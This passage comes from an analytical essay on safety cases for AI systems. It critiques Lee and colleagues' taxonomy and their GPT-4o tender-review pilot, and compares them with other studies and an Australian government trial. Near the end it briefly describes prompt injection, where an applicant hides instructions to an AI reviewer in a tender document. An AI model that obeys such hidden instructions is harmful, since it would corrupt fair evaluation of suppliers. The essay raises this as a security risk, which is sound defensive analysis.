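Those figures show interest in the toolkit, but not that anyone used it to rate a company or changed an investment because of it. Lee and colleagues planned to survey people who had downloaded it. They report no test of whether companies with better ratings later cause less harm or earn higher returns.

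Such a test would take years. Researchers could rate a group of companies and then track their AI incidents, fines and financial results. They would need incident records from outside the companies, because more open companies would report more of their own failures and might look worse as a result.

A quicker test would be to have two analysts rate the same company separately. The framework has a single description for scores of 2, 3 and 4, so one analyst could reasonably give a 2 where the other gave a 4. If they did that throughout, one would rate the company "weak" and the other "moderate".

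## Safety cases for AI systems

A total score can hide the one answer that matters, as the compliance and investor ratings both show. A safety case is longer but easier to dispute, because it must set out the reasoning and give evidence for each step. Civil aviation, nuclear power, rail, defence and healthcare all use safety cases, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute.

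Lee and colleagues build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). Suppose a government agency wants an AI system to help score suppliers' bids for a contract. The agency might claim that the system can't send bids outside the agency. Its evidence could be a test in which every attempted connection failed, and its argument would be that the system has no other way to send bids out. A critic who knows of another way can challenge the argument without disputing the test.

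### Why older methods don't carry over unchanged

An aircraft engineer works out how each part could fail and shows that the design can handle those failures. The software stays fixed after certification. In their January 2026 paper, Lee and six co-authors argue that this approach fails for AI in several ways. Developers discover a model's abilities only after training, so they can't list every hazard beforehand. Many tasks have no known correct answer to test against, and often nobody has formally checked the human process that the AI would replace. A supplier may also change the model after a customer has approved it.

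Lee and colleagues concede that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and equipment that changes over time. They argue that with AI, much more of the uncertainty remains after the design is finished.

Some safety engineers think AI researchers still have a lot to learn from established safety engineering methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that researchers have sketched for advanced AI and reworks one using those methods. The two positions are compatible, since a safety case for a new kind of hazard still needs a clear argument.

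### The review of 112 studies

The team searched four digital libraries, which returned 1,235 papers, and found another 807 through nine well-known papers on AI safety cases. Screening and a further search through references left 123, of which the team dropped 11 for low quality. The search ended in August 2025. Most of the safety cases in the remaining 112 studies claim that a system is safe under certain conditions and support this with test results. Lee and colleagues identify three common weaknesses:

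- **Vague acceptance criteria.** Many safety cases claim that a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing that the baseline is safe or how much worse would be too much.
- **Uneven evidence standards.** Red-team results and audits are common, but many authors don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence is.
- **Little monitoring in use.** At most 10% of the studies, or 11 of the 112, link claims to monitoring after release.

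The team scored each study's quality from 1 to 5 on eleven questions, but the published scores for the last 84 studies consist of just five different rows, repeated almost in rotation. All 16 studies that averaged below 3.0 have the same score as each other on every question. Separate assessments of 84 papers would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. It may be an error in preparing the table, but readers can't rely on the quality filter until the team explains it. The three weaknesses don't depend directly on these scores, though the team gives a figure for only the third.

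### Types of claim, argument and evidence

The taxonomy has three main types of claim. The examples here apply them to the agency's tender system.

| Claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | The system is safe outright, or at least as safe as an alternative | It scores tenders as reliably as the person it replaces |
| Constrained | The system is safe within stated limits | It is safe when authorised staff give it text-only tenders |
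| Capability-limited | The system is safe because it can't do something harmful | It can't connect to the internet |

Lee and colleagues divide capability limits into external controls, such as a guardrail that blocks a request, and limits within the model itself, such as training to refuse the request. The distinction matters because someone who steals the model can run it without the guardrail.

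The argument types use different kinds of reasoning:

| Argument | Main reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion | Every layer of protection meets its criteria, so the whole system does |
| Comparative | Induction or statistics from test results, or analogy with a similar system | The AI makes no more errors than human reviewers |
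| Risk-based | Statistics for a numerical limit, deduction for compliance with a guideline | The estimated risk is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25 |
| Causal | Often abduction, which means inferring the most plausible explanation | Crashes stopped after engineers fixed a memory leak, so the leak probably caused them |
| Capability-oriented | Deduction, supported by tests | The system has no network connection, so it can't send tenders outside |
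| Normative | Mostly deduction | The agency followed a recognised safety standard |

Calling an argument deductive can make it look stronger than it is. Lee and colleagues classify arguments from a model's trained refusals as deductive, but their example relies on refusals "across tested scenarios". Generalizing from those scenarios to untested ones is induction, which may fail. Similarly, their example of a guideline argument assumes that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risks, which is most of what the agency needs to prove.

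Evidence comes in seven families:

- Empirical evidence comes from tests and user studies, such as red teaming.
- Comparative evidence measures the system against people or other systems.
- Model-based evidence uses simulations or probability models to estimate risk.
- Expert-derived evidence is structured judgement, for example from a panel of procurement specialists.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that software obeys a rule.
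- Operational evidence includes logs and other records from real use.
- Mechanistic evidence explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

Lee and colleagues deliberately let the categories overlap. For instance, an argument from a safety guideline counts as both risk-based and normative. The overlap gives safety case authors some freedom, but two teams could label the same argument differently, and Lee and colleagues do not report testing how often this would happen.

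### Templates and patterns

A taxonomy names the kinds of parts in a safety case, a template shows how to arrange them, and a pattern is a reusable argument for a common problem. Lee and colleagues offer four patterns. For the tender system, "as reliable as a human" is an assertion-based claim in the taxonomy. A template prompts the agency to name the human process it is comparing the AI with, set a threshold, describe its evidence and decide what would trigger a new check. The agency can then use a pattern to argue that the AI is no worse than that process.

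**Discovery-driven evaluation** is for hazards that developers find through testing. If testers discover that a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, the developers work out why, add a filter and test again. They then argue that the remaining leak rate is below a set limit, and keep looking for other hazards.

**Marginal risk without ground truth** is for tasks with no known correct answers. It compares the AI with whatever the AI would replace, and the team applies it to the tender system.

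The **continuous evolution** pattern keeps a safety case current when the model, data or tools change. Developers show that they controlled the update, compare the new version with the old one and monitor safety indicators. The pattern's example requires "no statistically significant degradation", which is too weak because a small test can easily miss a real decline. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide gradual deterioration. For example, five updates that each add half a percentage point to the error rate add 2.5 points in total. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal this increase.

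Thresholds are for systems that must meet several numerical limits, such as limits on the probability of harm and on the ability to act autonomously. Developers state beforehand how they will combine the measurements and which limit takes priority if the limits conflict.

A customer-service chatbot might need several of these patterns at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that continuously updating the evidence and arguments would require a lot of automation. They suggest that language models could draft safety cases for people to check.

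### A more detailed template for one risk

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, address the risk that a model helps someone carry out cyberattacks. They use an inability argument, which claims that the model can't provide dangerous help even without safeguards. Developers first identify the easiest ways to cause harm, such as a technical non-expert using the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. They then test the model on tasks that represent the skills these attacks require. If the model can't enable the easiest attacks, it probably can't enable harder ones.

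The template also includes "defeaters", which are explicit reasons the argument might fail, such as test tasks being easier or harder than real attacks. Lee and colleagues cover many more situations, including updates and comparisons with human work, but their taxonomy has no category for defeaters. With one, the agency would have to consider, for example, that its human and AI reviewers might agree because they share a bias.

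Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because they thought a numerical one would suggest more precision than the tests could support. Lee and colleagues are more willing to use numbers, so defining what those numbers measure is especially important.

By 2024, according to UK AISI, Google DeepMind had proposed using safety cases for future systems, and Anthropic had drawn on the method when it updated its safety policy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes another way to document AI risks, a framework for outside assessors with a report template based partly on business accounting. The researchers tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and found early evidence that it works in both settings. Lee and colleagues have tried their approach on one system.

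### Measuring marginal risk

Lee and colleagues took the method for that trial from Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, which Lee co-wrote. The formula for marginal risk is:

MR = R(new) − R(baseline)

A negative result means the new system is less risky. R is a list of risks, including reliability, security, fairness, privacy and cost, so the subtraction gives a separate result for each.

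Chen and colleagues want to avoid relying on correct answers because they are often unavailable. The answer may be unknowable or too expensive to establish, or an organisation may refuse to collect it. It may also come too late, as when a supplier's fraud emerges years after a government hired the company.

None of the three measures, predictability, capability and "interaction dominance", directly measures harm. Predictability is whether a system gives similar results when someone repeats or rewords a task, so a reviewer who always favours large companies is very predictable despite being biased. Capability covers performance and efficiency. Interaction dominance is measured by having systems compete in games, such as trying to persuade each other.

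Under *MARIA*, one system is better than another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the AI is more consistent but less secure than the system it is compared with, neither can be ranked above the other without further tests or assumptions.

### The tender-evaluation case

Traditionally, two people score each government tender and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot that Lee and colleagues describe, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o replaces one of the two. Its prompt contains the tender and the scoring criteria. The team chose not to train it on past tenders, because it might then have agreed with human reviewers simply by copying their earlier decisions.

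The safety case claims that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. To test this, pairs of human reviewers and human–AI pairs independently assessed 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the human–AI pairs:

MR = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points

The team also set a tolerance of 5% and reported with 95% confidence that the new process stayed within it. The team concluded that the agency could safely adopt the AI reviewer and should keep monitoring agreement and fairness.

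The figures are hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues never define "inconsistency". It might be the average difference between scores or the share of criteria on which reviewers disagreed, but it can't be the share of tenders on which a pair disagreed, since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 tenders. An average difference of 2.8% could come from small disagreements on every tender or large ones on a few. Readers can't calculate a meaningful confidence interval from the published figures without knowing which measure was used, and the team doesn't report the interval it calculated.

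The tolerance is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues use the symbol Δ both for the difference of −0.2 points and for the 2.8% rate. In their marginal-risk pattern, the tolerance limits how much worse the new system may be than the old one. On that reading, five points above the 3% human baseline would allow 8% inconsistency, more than two and a half times the human rate. If 5% is a ceiling on the rate itself, the AI-assisted process could pass at 4.9% despite being less consistent than the human one. Neither reading tests whether the new process is "at least as" reliable. The team doesn't explain why it chose 5%, although it criticises vague acceptance criteria of this kind in its review.

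Agreement with human reviewers doesn't show that scores are correct either. Software that gave every tender 3 out of 5 without reading it would be within one point of a human reviewer whenever the human gave a 2, 3 or 4. If reviewers gave a 1 or 5 to only 15% of tenders, the software would agree with them to within a point 85% of the time.

Human reviewers may also behave differently in real use. The pairs in the trial worked independently, but the system is meant to give the remaining reviewer its assessment and reasons. A busy reviewer who reads these first may accept them, which would raise agreement without improving the decision.

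### Fairness and security

The claim covers safety and fairness, but the headline figures measure only consistency. Lee and colleagues say they measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' reasons, but give no results for either.

Chen and colleagues studied a very similar process, in which an AI reviewer scores applications to an organisation. They found slight shifts in scoring that might favour large vendors, and warned about prompt injection, where an applicant hides instructions to the AI in a document. This attack doesn't work on two human reviewers, so using an AI reviewer adds a security risk that the −0.2 figure doesn't include. Under *MARIA*'s own rule, a small gain in consistency could not offset that risk.

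Chen and colleagues give no figures for these findings and completed only the first two of their method's four phases, leaving calibration, games and the final ranking of the systems for later. Even so, their results are a good reason to doubt that the tender process meets the fairness part of its claim.

### A government trial with real applications

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has tested a similar arrangement for suppliers that want to join its Digital Marketplace, a panel from which government bodies hire IT workers and consultants. Pollock (2025) reports in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* that the DTA worked with Data61 on its trials. The two projects may well be connected, though Lee and colleagues don't name the agency in their case.

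The DTA's trial used 268 past applications. Two people scored the supplier's case study within one point of each other 81% of the time, compared with 84% for a person and the AI, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. Scores differed by an average of 0.92 points between two people and 0.76 between a person and the AI.

| Source | Material | Two people | Person and AI |
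|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 200 synthetic tenders | 3.0% inconsistency | 2.8% inconsistency |
| Chen and colleagues | Applications to an organisation | Higher agreement | Generally lower agreement |
| iTnews, on the DTA | 268 past applications | 81% within one point | 84% within one point |

These results conflict on whether replacing a person makes reviews more consistent. The DTA's disagreement rates of 19% and 16% are far above Lee and colleagues' 3.0% and 2.8%, so the teams probably measured different things or the synthetic tenders were much easier to score. The DTA's three-point improvement is about eight applications and could be chance. The agency planned a larger test with 6,448 applications. The DTA also measured correlation, which would reveal software that gives everyone a 3, but iTnews doesn't report the result.

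The marketplace attracts about 20,000 applications, which would need 40,000 reviews if two people assessed each one. Instead, one person and the AI could assess each application, with a second person reviewing only those on which they disagreed. If they disagreed on 16%, the total would fall to about 23,200 human reviews, before any third opinions.

The DTA has added safeguards that matter more than a small gain in agreement. Pollock reports that the AI can't reject an application or decide whether it offers value for money. If its score differs significantly from the human's, or if the case study is rated unacceptable, the agency sets the AI's score aside and brings in a second person. These safeguards protect suppliers from unfair rejection. They do less to catch weak suppliers that both the human and the AI overrate, although a senior official still reviews applications when the two scores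 agree.

In its *AI transparency statement*, the DTA gave February 2026 as the start date for the new process. A copy that ANU Cybernetics tracks, last changed in May 2026, lists AI recommendations on applications among the agency's current uses, with a human making the decision. The DTA says it oversees AI through a pilot government assurance framework, an internal register of AI uses and named people responsible for each system, but it doesn't mention a safety case.
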